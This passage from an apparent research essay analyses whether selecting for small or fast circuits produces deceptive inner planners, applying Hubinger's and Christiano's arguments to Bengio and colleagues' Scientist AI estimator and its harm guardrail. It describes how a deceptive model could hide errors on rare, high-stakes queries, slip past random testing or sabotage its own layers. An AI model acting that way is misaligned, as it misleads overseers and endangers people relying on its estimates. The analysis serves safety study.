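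The length of training matters too. The shift from a general solution to a memorized one, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, occurred with 16 to 128 tasks. Carroll and colleagues explain it with the same trade-off between loss and complexity. The theory implies that networks trained on any finite number of tasks should eventually switch to the memorized solution, since it fits the training data better. Carroll and colleagues do not know why their networks kept the general solution, ridge regression, when there were many tasks. The networks may have needed more capacity or training, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference.

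Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the trade-off into a formula. They treat a network as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor and a general one. After n steps of training on D tasks, the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

η = γ · n^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − C(D).

Here ΔL(D) is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks, and C(D) is a penalty for its greater complexity. The experimenters fit three numbers to the data: α, γ and an exponent inside the penalty. The memorizing predictor takes over when η reaches zero, which happens at

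n* = [C(D) / (γ · ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, the outer exponent is 2, so adding enough tasks to double the penalty and halve the advantage in loss would delay the switch by a factor of 16.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on classification, and on predicting the next ball from an urn with unknown contents. The predicted weights correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the networks actually were to each predictor. Wider networks memorized more, apparently because they penalized complexity less.

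On this account, the threshold may be only a very long delay before memorization. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold a network keeps approaching the general method however long it trains, but Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. With 256 and 512 tasks, their regression networks kept approaching both the general and the memorizing predictors, but they approached the memorizing one faster. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) favours a real threshold, which it estimates at about 7,000 tasks for its own networks. The time those networks took to memorize grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − D)², where D is the number of tasks, so going from 5,000 tasks to 6,000 would quadruple it.

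*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) presents a theory that predicts how much data specialization takes, without fitting any parameters to the networks. In its model, each document comes from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the K words in a vocabulary. A specialized predictor has learned the topics and infers which one a document comes from. A general predictor counts words. If c of the first t words were "river", it assigns a probability of (c + 1)/(t + K) to the next word being "river". This is the formula from the seed example, extended from two outcomes to K.

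The specialized predictor emerges only when the words in the training data outnumber the probabilities that define the topics, one for each vocabulary word in each topic. With a vocabulary of 64 words, that takes well over 2,048 words of data for 32 topics and well over 524,288 for 8,192 topics. The amount of data needed to learn the general predictor doesn't depend on the number of topics, so when there are many topics, networks learn it first. One-layer transformers behaved as predicted. At their best point in training, those trained on 32 topics matched the specialized predictor and those trained on 8,192 matched the general one. Cagnetta and Christensen still expect any sufficiently expressive network to specialize eventually, given unlimited data and training.

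*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a simpler model of training. With 10 tasks, the error on new tasks rises as training continues, and with 100 tasks it falls steadily.

Whether the threshold is real matters little for a narrow estimator, because these accounts agree that few tasks and long training favour stored solutions. It matters more for an estimator that answers arbitrary questions. If the threshold is only a delay, more training could eventually replace this estimator's general learning with stored models, but the number of tasks would be so large that this might take far more training than is practical.

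### A narrow subject can be deep

A single kind of question can require little reasoning or a lot. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but *Risks from Learned Optimization* points out that the best chess programs search through possible moves. Restricting a system to chess removes every other subject but still leaves practically endless new positions.

The paper gives an even narrower example, in which a system only has to solve one maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of the correct turns may take more bits than a general procedure for solving mazes. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a system that can solve any maze. But a minimal circuit would store the turns, since that takes far fewer gates than finding them, so a single question is harmless for minimal circuits however hard it is.

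A narrow subject can still require general reasoning if its contexts vary enough. Suppose an estimator answers only whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure, but has to do so given any collection of trial reports. A good answer may depend on sample sizes, why patients dropped out, what other drugs they took, and whether someone invented the data. By the earlier rough estimate, 43 yes-or-no facts in the context are enough to make a table of unrelated answers larger than a general reasoner. Heuristics could handle ordinary reports with far fewer gates, but they might fail on reports written to mislead.

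Predicting one planner can be just as demanding. Christiano's original example was a circuit that predicts his behaviour, which is a very narrow subject. But if the context is that someone has just handed him a mathematical problem, predicting what he will write may require solving it. Similarly, if a firm plans its deliveries with powerful software, forecasting its routes accurately may take nearly as much planning as the firm does.

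Training adds a further difficulty when the only question is about a single scientific result. The definition of a minimal circuit takes the correct posterior as given, but developers usually don't know it. To estimate whether an untested drug will work, they have to train the network on questions about other drugs and hope that it applies what it learned to the new one, so the training questions must be broader than the question they want answered.

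Which questions developers remove may therefore matter more than how many. *Risks from Learned Optimization* raises a worry like Yudkowsky's, that a system able to reason about people could reuse that ability to optimize for itself. By that reasoning, a wide range of questions about tides, alloys and migrating birds may be safer than a narrow range about negotiators. But leaving out questions about people may not be enough, because people write much of the training data and modelling the writers can help predict what they wrote.

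### Rare questions barely affect an average

Suppose the loss on each query is between 0 and 1, the query weights add up to 1, and the average loss is at most ε. Take any group of queries with total weight m, and let L be the average loss within the group. The group adds mL to the overall average, and the other queries cannot add less than zero. So mL ≤ ε, and

L ≤ ε/m.

Once m is as small as ε, the bound is 1 or more and rules nothing out. With ε = 0.01, it gives these limits:

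| Group's share of the weight | Largest possible average loss in the group |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.5 |
| 1% or less | 1 |

Suppose an estimator answers a million queries a day and 1,000 of them are about dams. It could get every dam question completely wrong and use only a tenth of its permitted error. Honest errors would probably be spread over many subjects, but a planner could concentrate its errors on the answers that matter most to its goal.

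Narrowing helps here. If the estimator answers only questions about dams, the same standard limits its average loss on them to 0.01. But the problem returns within the narrower range. If one dam question in 1,000 concerns a dam that someone has sabotaged, the standard again doesn't limit the loss on those questions. To keep the average loss on them below 0.05, developers would need an overall average of 0.00005, which is 200 times stricter. Heuristics are likely to fail on such unusual cases, so the stricter standard could bring back the general reasoner that narrowing was meant to remove.

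Developers also have to estimate the average loss from a sample. If a deceptive circuit changes its behaviour only on questions with a total weight of one in a million, a test of 100,000 randomly chosen queries has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them.

Lowering a question's weight is therefore a poor way to make the estimator safe on that question.

### Questions that training did not include

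People who use an estimator may not ask the questions it trained on. If they only ask some of the same questions more often, the bound on average training loss still gives some protection. If that bound is ε and no query becomes more than r times as common, the new average loss is at most rε. With ε = 0.01 and r = 5, it is at most 0.05. This guarantee doesn't cover queries that had no weight in training, because no value of r is large enough for them.

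A network may handle new tasks well within a narrow range and fail outside it. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of training tasks and the width of the region they came from, measured as an angle. When trained on many tasks from a narrow region, transformers could learn new tasks from that region but not from outside it. They did well outside the region only when the angle exceeded about 120 degrees, a threshold that barely changed with the number of layers or the number of weights defining each task. The networks trained on narrow regions still learned from their input, but they could not apply that learning more widely.

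Experiments have produced conflicting results on how far such learning generalizes. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that many papers on linear regression report good results even when the test data differ from the training data, while in a recent experiment with language, such learning generally worked only on data like the training data.

Errors outside the range aren't necessarily deceptive. The memorizer in the slope example gets a new task wrong simply because it has no better answer stored. Narrowing the range might therefore replace a few malign errors with a larger number of ordinary ones. That could be an improvement if people know where the estimator is unreliable, but a confident wrong answer about a dam can do a lot of damage even if it isn't deceptive.

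Developers could make the system refuse questions outside its range. If it only estimates probabilities about rivers, a filter could easily reject a question about bridges. It would be much harder to filter out a question about a river whose records someone has falsified, because nothing in the wording distinguishes it from the questions the system should answer.

### What narrowing weakens and what it costs

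Narrowing the range of questions mainly weakens Hubinger's first premise, that the smallest circuit searches for a policy and then runs it. If the questions fall into a few shallow kinds, the circuit can use built-in models or heuristics instead of searching. This is a good reason to expect less internal search in an estimator for tides than in one that answers any question, but a much weaker reason to expect less in an estimator for one company's strategy or one disputed field of medicine.

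Narrowing the range of questions has a mixed effect on the second premise, that the search returns a deceptive model on some task. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that complex environments encourage a system to pursue proxies, which are useful subgoals of the kind Wei Dai described, because such environments offer more proxies and pursuing one directly saves more computation there. A simpler range of questions should reduce this pressure.

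But a narrow range also provides less evidence about which goal a system has learned. In the paper's example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to go to doors or to red things, with the same training score either way. Mazes with blue doors would reveal the difference, as falsified records would for the flood model. The variety that makes internal search more useful can therefore also make a wrong goal easier to detect. Developers who want the benefit of narrowing would do better to restrict the subjects but vary the conditions within each subject as widely as they can.

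Developers can avoid the problem more directly by building many narrow services. If they select each circuit for its own subject, nothing favors a shared learner. In the example with mushrooms, rivers and bridges, they would get three honest models that together use 38 percent more gates than the deceptive learner.

They also lose questions that cross subjects, such as whether a flood will wash away a bridge. With 100 subjects, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a service for each combination would bring back much of the variety that the division was meant to remove. Training may also become less efficient. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity* found that a network trained on three types of regression together learned much faster than networks trained on each type separately.

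The loss of usefulness would be especially serious for the Scientist AI. One of its intended uses, which Bengio and colleagues include in their case for safety, is as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm. The guardrail's questions depend on what the other system might do. Developers could keep them narrow for a system that only opens and closes dam gates, but a guardrail for a general-purpose agent needs a range of questions about as wide as the agent's range of actions.

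## Does fixing the list of questions in advance avoid it?

Developers who know what they want to ask could fix the questions before building the estimator. They might write a short list of complete queries, allow every query up to a certain length, or choose one question and ask it in whatever context arises. A short list keeps planners out of the smallest circuit, though someone still has to supply the answers. A length limit or a single question restricts the estimator much less than it seems.

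### A short list written out in full

As with the single maze, the difficulty of the questions on a fixed list makes no difference to the size of the smallest circuit. If the list contains one query, the smallest circuit outputs a constant and needs no gates. If it contains two, and a single input bit tells them apart, each bit of the answer is 0, 1, the input bit or its opposite, so one NOT gate is enough. By the earlier rough estimate, a table of 1,000 unrelated 8-bit answers to numbered queries takes about 600 gates. That is not many more than it takes to multiply two 8-bit numbers, and too few for a planner that models the world and works out when to mislead people.

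A reader of Christiano's post made a similar point about weather forecasting. The smallest circuit that gives one day's temperature correctly just outputs a constant. For any number of past days, some circuits compress the records of those days and return garbage for every other day. The reader asked how many days the list must contain before the smallest circuit is one that simulates the weather, and guessed that the number is very large. Ten years of daily temperatures at 8 bits each fit into about 2,000 gates, so the smallest circuit for a list of that length would be a table, useless for forecasting.

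A complete list also makes it easy to refuse other questions, because the system can reject any query that doesn't match an entry character for character. Whether a query falls within a narrow subject is less clear-cut.

### Where the answers come from

Fixing the list of questions in advance moves the risk from the circuit to the process that produces the answers, since someone has to find the answers before a circuit can store them. Suppose developers list 1,000 dams and use a large general estimator to fill in the probability that each will fail within a year. If a planner inside that estimator understates the probability for three dams, the table will too. The table has no aims and copies its source perfectly, but the people living below those dams are no safer.

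Copying the answers into a table still has some value. The source has to give every answer before anyone uses the table, so a planner can't wait to see who is asking or whether testing is over. The list is also short enough to check completely. If three of the 1,000 answers are false, checking 100 at random has a 27 percent chance of including at least one of them, and checking 500 has an 88 percent chance. Checking all 1,000 finds all three if the checks are sound.

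Some answers are much easier to check than others. In their rules for training data, Bengio and colleagues count a record as a factual observation only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. This suggests a useful standard for checking answers, because people who can confirm an answer in one of these ways don't have to trust whoever proposed it. Confirming an answer can also take far less work than finding it. A computer can multiply two proposed factors of a large number in an instant, even if finding them would take years.

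A probability is harder to check. Suppose the table gives each of the 1,000 dams a 0.01 chance of failing this year. If those probabilities are right and the failures are independent, we should expect about ten failures, give or take three. If three of the dams actually have a 0.9 chance of failing, we should expect about 12.7. People could easily attribute the difference to chance, and they would get the evidence only after the dams had failed.

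Developers may also have to trust the tool that turns the answers into a circuit. A short list leaves most inputs unspecified, and Carmosino and colleagues describe finding the smallest circuit for such a partial list as hard under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A tool that could do this for long lists would itself be a powerful search process. Developers could easily check that its circuit matched the list, but this would not reveal what the circuit did on other inputs. For a short list, they can avoid relying on such a tool by writing the table directly and accepting a few extra gates.

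### Every query up to a length limit

The formal description of the Predictor uses "fixed" in a much weaker sense. Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor on "a fixed countable family of queries of bounded token length". With a finite vocabulary, the length limit makes this family finite, but it does not make it small. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a query can be 100 tokens long, the number of strings of that length is

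50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but even two sensible choices for each token would give 2^100 queries, or about 10^30. In the earlier illustration, heuristics became as large as a general reasoner at 10^15. A network that trained on a trillion different queries would have seen about one in 10^18 of the family, so it would have to generalize to almost every question on the list.

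Fixing the family of queries serves a mathematical purpose by letting Bengio and colleagues compare an estimator with the posterior on each query. They also rely on the family being enormous when they argue that dangerous estimators are rare.

In practice, they expect y to be short and the context x to be in conjunctive normal form, a list of conditions that must all hold, where each condition may offer alternatives. An example is "it rained or the dam opened, and the bridge was closed". Every logical combination of statements has an equivalent in this form, so the format doesn't limit what a context can express. Six yes-or-no statements have 2^64 logically different combinations, or about 1.8 × 10^19, though a length limit may exclude the longest.

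The task is easier than that number makes it look. Six statements can be true or false in 64 ways, or 128 if we include y. A circuit can store the posterior probability of each of the 128 cases. To answer a query, it adds up the cases that fit the context, adds up those in which y is also true, and divides the second total by the first. Tens of thousands of gates would be enough to answer all of these queries, with no search for a model and no planner. With 40 statements, however, this method would have to store about two trillion probabilities, and the Predictor's queries can draw on far more than 40 statements.

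The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning they require. A huge family of queries is easy if all the answers follow from a few stored numbers. The Predictor's answers don't, because its family includes questions about medicine, law, computer programs and anything else that people can describe within the length limit. It also includes statements about the answers the Predictor has released, such as whether it gave a 0.2 chance of rain.

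### One question in many contexts

A guardrail can use the same question every time. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Before deployment, the surrounding system uses the Predictor to estimate the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty, and compares these estimates with preset thresholds.

In the version that Bengio and colleagues analyse, the designers specify a single harmful event H. The context c changes from case to case. It typically includes the context of the query that the system is about to answer, and it can include a history of earlier queries. Before releasing an answer q, the system calculates

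logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, release nothing),

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). It withholds the answer if this difference is at least α, a threshold the designers choose. For example, if the estimated probability of harm is 0.002 with the answer and 0.001 without it, the difference is about 0.69, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

Fixing H saves the few gates that would otherwise read the question, but the context can still vary widely. Each answer the guardrail checks requires two harm estimates, one for releasing it and one for withholding it. If a system answers only 1,000 different questions but the context includes the last ten, there are 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible histories. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with 100 safety-critical turns for each of 100 users. The guardrail would have to assess the same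 kind of harm 10,000 times, after a different conversation each time.

A context can also contain a different question. Suppose an agent proposes to install a program that checks whether a formula has a solution and opens a dam's floodgates if it does. If nothing else could cause a flood, the probability of harm equals the probability that the formula has a solution. The same construction works for anything a program or person can check before acting, such as whether a share price has fallen or an official is out of town. A guardrail that was accurate for every such action would have to answer all of these questions accurately, so the earlier hardness results apply to it.

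Few real actions are so contrived, and a minimal circuit only has to do well on average. But a hostile agent has good reason to look for actions that a guardrail misjudges. Using one question lets developers devote much more of the training to judging harm, and Bengio and colleagues require safety-relevant queries to have a minimum share of the training weight. But an unusual context may still have almost no weight, as with the sabotaged dam.

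Christiano's example of predicting his own behaviour is also one question with a varying context. A reader used it to argue that making a circuit smaller can remove a safeguard. Suppose the task is to predict what Christiano will say about an input after n steps of thought, where n can be any number up to k. One circuit chains k one-step simulators and uses extra gates to select the output of the nth. A smaller circuit omits those gates and always uses the last output. This gives the right answers if Christiano commits to never changing his answer during the extra steps on any input that could appear in training. On all other inputs, he can use the extra steps as he likes.

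The example depends on an unusually cooperative arrangement between a person and his own simulation, but it shows a drawback of fixing test contexts in advance. The simulated person has to know which inputs might count, and he could learn that from a published list.

### Why counting tasks does not settle it

A fixed question is a single task, but Hubinger's argument can still apply to it, because the combined task in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* is also a single fixed task. Joining mushrooms, rivers and bridges into one task left the smallest circuit unchanged.

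The number of tasks depends on how we describe the work. We can treat "will this action cause harm?" as one task or divide it into separate tasks for patches, payments and emails. The smallest circuit is the same either way if the queries, weights and required accuracy stay the same.

Fixing the set of questions in advance avoids the problem if three conditions hold. First, the answers are known or easy to check, so developers don't have to trust another reasoner. Second, the set has few inputs, so a table of answers takes fewer gates than a general search. Third, nobody relies on the circuit for anything outside the set, so its behaviour on other inputs does no harm.

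Developers can relax the limit on inputs if they know a simple rule and can prove that the circuit follows it. A circuit that checks whether two numbers multiply to give a third can handle an enormous number of inputs without searching for anything.

A guardrail for a simple dam controller could meet all three conditions. Suppose the controller can move one gate to any of 120 positions, and the system rounds the water level to one of 50 values. For each of the 6,000 combinations, the guardrail has to determine whether the flow would exceed the capacity of the channel below. Engineers can measure the channel, calculate every answer and ask a second team to repeat the work. A table of yes-or-no answers would take about 500 logic gates, and the system could refuse all other queries. If silt later narrowed the channel, some answers would be wrong, but only because the measurements were out of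 date.

Now suppose the guardrail has to predict whether a software patch for the same controller will cause a flood. This is still one question about one dam, but it meets none of the three conditions. There are far too many possible patches to list, developers often have no easy way to check what a patch will do, and the guardrail is useful only if it can assess patches that nobody has written yet. The table of 6,000 answers would also no longer be enough if each query came with a 100-token note from the operator that could affect the answer.

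## Can a preference for small circuits be extended to the internal search?

A guardrail that has to judge software patches nobody has written yet probably needs to learn internally, even if developers narrow its subject or fix its question. Developers could instead try to make that learning safe. Hubinger's counterexample works because selecting for a small circuit doesn't make the circuit's own search select for small models. If it did, the search in the bridge example would have chosen the smaller, honest model over the planner.

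### Forwarding the guarantee

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger calls this open problem "forwarding the guarantee". Let P be the preference that developers use to select a circuit, and let F(P) be the preference that the winning circuit applies in its own search. The preference forwards if

F(P) = P.

It then holds at every depth, even if the inner search finds a model that searches for another model. In the bridge example, P was "fewest gates", but F(P) was "take the first of five candidates that fits".

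Hubinger compares this to tiling agents, the problem of how an agent can build successors that keep its goals and build their own successors in the same way. His version of the problem is to find which training processes produce models that would use the same training process themselves.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger again expects a fast search to favour simple algorithms, because they are the easiest to reach. Developers who select for speed to avoid the dangers of simplicity may therefore get an internal search that favours simplicity. Hubinger replies that other preferences may have the same problem, since the simplest search algorithm need not measure simplicity as the developers did. But this shows only that speed may be no worse than simplicity in this respect.

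### Charging programs for deceptive reasoning

Yonadav Shavit, in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), argues that selecting for both speed and simplicity should favour honest programs. He compares three optimizers:

- An honest one stores a good approximation of the intended objective and pursues it.
- A simple deceptive one stores a very simple objective of its own. On every task it has to work out that it should please the training process, and then what the training process rewards.
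- A fast deceptive one stores both objectives and checks which to pursue, for instance by looking for the factors of RSA-2048.

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one because the check needs extra instructions and extra time. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so which of those two scores better depends on how many steps of running time count as much as one bit of program length.

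Suppose the honest program needs 300 bits to store the intended objective, and the deceptive program needs 20 to store the simple one. The honest program runs for a million steps, and the deceptive program runs for 50,000 more to work out what training rewards. If every 100 steps add a one-bit penalty, the extra steps add 500 bits, and the honest program is favored by 220 bits. But the speed prior described earlier divides a program's weight by its number of steps, which adds only the logarithm of the running time to its length. The extra steps then add log2 1.05, or about 0.07 bits, and the deceptive program is favored by almost 280 bits.

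Shavit's argument therefore works only if storing a fact takes less computation than deriving it again. He expects this to be true because rediscovering a fact by search means considering other candidates too. He also points to chess programs, where matching a few years of better heuristics takes an exponential increase in computing power. He calls the intuition vague, however. One commenter expects the computation needed to work out the intended objective to shrink towards zero as optimizers become more competent.

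Shavit also considers an optimizer that finds a faster optimizer, which then finds an even faster one. Rederiving facts might then take less and less computation. He doubts that this happens, partly because he can't think of an example in nature or human development. Another commenter objects that all three programs contain the same general-purpose optimizer, each given a different goal, and that nobody knows how to train a network to develop such a part. Shavit replies that the programs are only simplifications.

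Shavit compares finished programs by length and speed. Even if the honest program wins, the forwarding problem remains, because Hubinger's circuit wins that kind of comparison and then finds a deceptive model through its own search.

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) refines the idea by distinguishing the maximum computation a program can use on any query from the average. Suppose an honest program spends 20 steps on a question about tides and 100 on one about a dam. A misbehaving program does the same but spends 30 more steps on the tide question planning a deception. Both have a maximum of 100 steps, so limiting the maximum doesn't separate them. Their averages are 60 and 75, so selecting for a low average favours the honest program.

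In theory, developers could start with a very small average budget and raise it slowly until the search finds a program that performs well. In practice, they could let a network make repeated passes over a question and penalize the number of passes, or let it answer from an early layer when it needs no more computation. The essay warns that an already deceptive network might sabotage its early layers to get more computation.

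Every gate in a Boolean circuit operates on every query, so maximum and average running time are the same. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* explains that average running time then equals circuit size.

The essay concedes that the fastest program might run a search that favours deceptive models if the candidates it considers aren't diverse enough, but calls this unlikely. The hope is that for every misbehaving program, the search space contains an honest one that does the same useful work but does nothing when the other would misbehave. A small circuit may not be able to search a space that large, even if developers can. In the bridge example, the smallest learner stopped after five models, and the honest one was ninth on the list.

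### Making the inner search inherit the preference

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* calls forwarding the biggest obstacle to an effective speed prior. It discusses work by James Lucassen, who spent a summer looking for preferences that forward and reported that almost nothing worked.

He began with a simple search method called dovetailing, which lists programs from shortest to longest. Each round, it adds the next program to those already running and runs all of them for one more step. A program at position k that needs t steps finishes in roughly round k + t. For example, a 10-bit program at about position 1,000 that needs 5,000 steps finishes around round 6,000. A 12-bit program at about position 4,000 that needs 500 steps finishes around round 4,500, so the search returns the 12-bit program instead. Even a very simple search can therefore favour speed to some extent,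 which suggests that some mixture of speed and simplicity might reproduce itself.

The mixture depends on the ratio of programs the search adds to steps it runs in each round. But the search program has to store that ratio. A ratio of 1 to 1 takes almost no space, while 99 to 100 takes about 13 bits, so almost identical mixtures can require very different amounts of space. Lucassen could not establish that any mixture reproduces itself.

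A fixed point, meaning an outer preference that leads to an identical inner one, may not exist. Suppose the best circuit's inner search gives speed a weight of 0.3 whenever the developers' preference gives it at least 0.5, and a weight of 0.7 otherwise. No weight then leads to itself. Many theorems that guarantee a fixed point require F, the function from outer preference to inner preference, to be continuous. Lucassen expected F to jump, because a slight change in the outer preference can make a completely different search the best one.

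His most promising idea was to require circuits to be trees, in which each gate sends its output to only one place. He argued that tasks could not share gates in such a circuit, so the smallest tree for a set of tasks would contain the smallest tree for each task. A wasteful model for one task would then make the whole tree too large.

This argument seems to work only if each task has its own output. Suppose one task is to compute x OR y and another is to compute x OR z. A tree can select y or z according to the task, then feed the result and x into a single OR gate. That gate serves both tasks but sends its output to only one place. In Hubinger's combined task, the circuit receives one case at a time, so it can share gates near the output in this way. A posterior estimator also uses the same output for all its queries.

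Trees are also very inefficient. A circuit can determine whether an odd number of 1,024 bits are 1 with 4,092 gates, by combining the bits with 1,023 copies of a four-gate circuit that tests whether two bits differ. Each copy uses its inputs twice, so a tree has to duplicate the gates that compute them. A tree that combines the bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, needs about 1.4 million gates. Lucassen also suspected that trees would generalize badly because they would grow so much with larger sets of hypotheses.

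He then considered changing how much each part of a search costs. A search that tries n candidates costs about

n(m + f + l) + f*,

where m is the cost of proposing a candidate, f the cost of running it, l the cost of scoring it, and f* the cost of running the winner on the actual query. With 1,000 candidates, m = l = 50 and f = f* = 1,000, the total is 1,101,000 steps. The final run accounts for less than 0.1 percent of that, so there is little reason to look for a faster winner.

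Lucassen suggested giving the model a tool for running and scoring candidates, and counting the tool's steps at a small fraction of their number. If they counted for a thousandth as much, the total would fall to 52,050 steps, but 50,000 of those would be spent proposing candidates. The search would then favour models that are easy to propose, which probably means simple ones again. A model might also disguise other work as candidates so that it counted for less.

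He also considered making the learning explicit. At each stage, the model would either answer the question or write a learning program for the next stage, and developers would count only the running time of the program that finally answers. But if the model sees the actual question, it can work out the answer first and then write a program that just prints it. If it doesn't see the question, it can't tailor the learning program to it, which was the reason for using learning.

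### Would perfect forwarding prove too much?

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives a reason to doubt that any training method could pass a speed prior on perfectly to a model's internal search. The minimum circuit size problem is to find the size of the smallest circuit that computes a function whose outputs are already known. Santhanam showed in 2020 that, given an unproven conjecture, this problem is hard on average in a certain sense exactly when one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and private-key cryptography depends on them. If the conjecture holds and training could quickly find the smallest circuit at every level, private-key cryptography would be impossible.

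This argument is not conclusive. The problems on which the method fails might be too unusual to matter, or the method might find circuits that are nearly the smallest. Whether "nearly" is good enough depends on how much extra computation deception takes. Suppose the smallest honest model for bridges takes 400 gates and the smallest deceptive one takes 450. A search that always comes within 10 percent of the minimum returns a model of at most 440 gates, which is too small to be deceptive. If the search only comes within 20 percent, it may return a model with 480 gates, which could be deceptive. Nobody has measured this gap for a realistic task, and it could be very small if a planner uses mostly the same circuitry as an honest model.

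### Is minimization an innocent bystander?

Christiano returned to his question in 2021, in a comment on his original post. He accepted Hubinger's argument as a "reasonably convincing negative answer", but asked whether the search for minimal circuits itself causes the deception. In the counterexample, the circuit finds the deceptive model by a different kind of search. If searching for minimal circuits were safe, developers could try to get the circuit to search for minimal circuits too.

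His proposal relies on human evaluators who judge the AI's answers. Suppose developers have a safe search method that performs as well as the alternatives, and use it to find a forecaster. When asked whether a dam will last 50 years, the forecaster searches for a model that fits past dams, without using the safe method, and reports what that model predicts. Nobody can check a 50-year forecast in time, so the evaluators have to judge it by how the forecaster arrived at it. If they understand why the safe method is better, they will trust its forecast over the other method's when the two disagree. Their judgments therefore push the forecaster to use the safe method in its own searches too.

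This lets evaluators reward forwarding, so the outer preference need not have that property by itself. But the evaluators must be able to tell which method the forecaster used, and a safe method must exist. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether a speed-based approach could work recursively, but he found it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not put people off such approaches.

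In the bridge example, minimization is partly responsible for the outcome. The learner with nine candidates was honest and scored better, and it lost only because it had 240 more gates. Selecting for a small circuit excluded the more careful search that would have rejected the planner, though it did not give the planner its goal.

Christiano's remedy is also hard to apply to the Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior. An evaluator's trust in the Predictor's method would therefore not count towards the Predictor's score.

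### The posterior already contains a preference

Hubinger's tasks reward performance, so an inner search can prefer any kind of model that performs well enough. But the correct answer to a posterior query depends on a particular weighting of hypotheses, set by the prior and the data. An inner search that replaces this weighting with a preference for fast hypotheses will generally give different answers.

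Suppose hypotheses A and B explain the data equally well. A is 10 bits shorter, but takes 2^20 times as long to run, or about a million times. Each bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight. If the prior also adds the base-2 logarithm of running time to the length, each doubling of the running time halves the weight too:

| What the prior penalizes | Advantage of A in bits | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
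|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 |
| Description length and log running time | 10 − 20 = −10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 |

Suppose A implies that a dam will hold and B implies that it will fail. The probability that it holds is then 0.999 under one prior and 0.001 under the other. So if the target penalizes only description length, an inner search that also penalizes running time gets this query almost completely wrong.

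The target constrains the search only through the answers. If A and B both gave the dam a 0.3 chance of failing, their relative weights would make no difference to the answer. The constraint is also weak if A and B disagree only on rare queries, since those queries barely affect the average error.

Where the constraint does apply, it works against both Hubinger's argument and the remedy. The learner in the bridge example took the first model that fit. When several models fit and disagree, an accurate estimator must instead weigh them as the prior requires, so a planner gets no extra weight for coming first on the list.

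The target doesn't specify how the circuit calculates its answers, though. The seed counter described earlier gives the same result as averaging over every possible sprouting rate, without running a separate model for each. A preference for small circuits can therefore favour shortcuts like this without changing the weight of any hypothesis. But if there is no shortcut and B's predictions take a million gates, A's may take about a trillion. A circuit of a billion gates would then have to leave A out or approximate its predictions. So a small circuit may behave as if its prior penalized slow hypotheses, even when the target does not.

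### What a description-length prior implies

The prior that Bengio and colleagues describe favours shorter causal models exponentially. A prior that depended only on length would give A its 1,024-to-1 advantage over B, no matter how long A took to run. If the Predictor reached the minimum of its training objective, its inner search could not favour B for being faster.

This matters for the malign-prior argument, in which strategic agents live in universes that are short to describe but slow to simulate. An inner search that ignored slow hypotheses would also ignore those universes. But if those universes had enough weight in the posterior to affect an answer, training towards that posterior would penalize the omission. Bengio and colleagues count limited computation as a source of error in the Predictor's approximation, and leave measuring its effect to future work.

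Developers could instead make the prior penalize running time. The formal definition requires every causal model to have a positive prior probability, and dividing a model's weight by a finite number of steps keeps it positive. Developers would have to decide what to time, because the same causal model may answer one question quickly and another slowly. This change is an inference from the definition, not a proposal by Bengio and colleagues.

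Bengio and colleagues also note that many programs can implement the same causal model. Suppose one version of A is 12 bits longer than the original but runs as fast as B. This version is 2 bits longer than B, so it gets a quarter of B's weight. Together, the two versions give A's predictions a probability of about 0.2 instead of 0.001. A penalty on running time therefore most reduces the probability of slow hypotheses that have no reasonably short, fast equivalent.

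Some of those hypotheses may be true. Hubinger observes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that quantum mechanics takes very little space to write down but is hard to simulate, and that there is no sign that nature uses the known shortcuts. He also describes balls bouncing in a box. If nearly all the collisions in the training data are between neighbours, a speed prior favours a model that checks only for those collisions, and the model's predictions fail once the balls mix. But he suggests that speed may be a good guide to living things, because evolution selected them to use energy efficiently.

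The developers would also have to choose how heavily to penalize running time. If its logarithm counted half as much, A and B would have equal weight, and the probability that the dam holds would be 0.5. The existing data can't settle the choice, because A and B fit them equally well. Hubinger points out that ranking models by circuit size avoids this choice, because the number of gates is a kind of description length. But he knows of no clear reason to think that circuit size balances speed and simplicity correctly.

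## Does training only for honest posteriors answer the argument?

Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method is very unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors add up to serious harm, whatever computation produces those errors. They do not restrict the Predictor's internal search. Their argument is the strongest available reply to Hubinger's argument as it applies to posterior estimators. They do not discuss minimal circuits, so treating their argument as a reply to his is an inference.

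### Separating claims from facts

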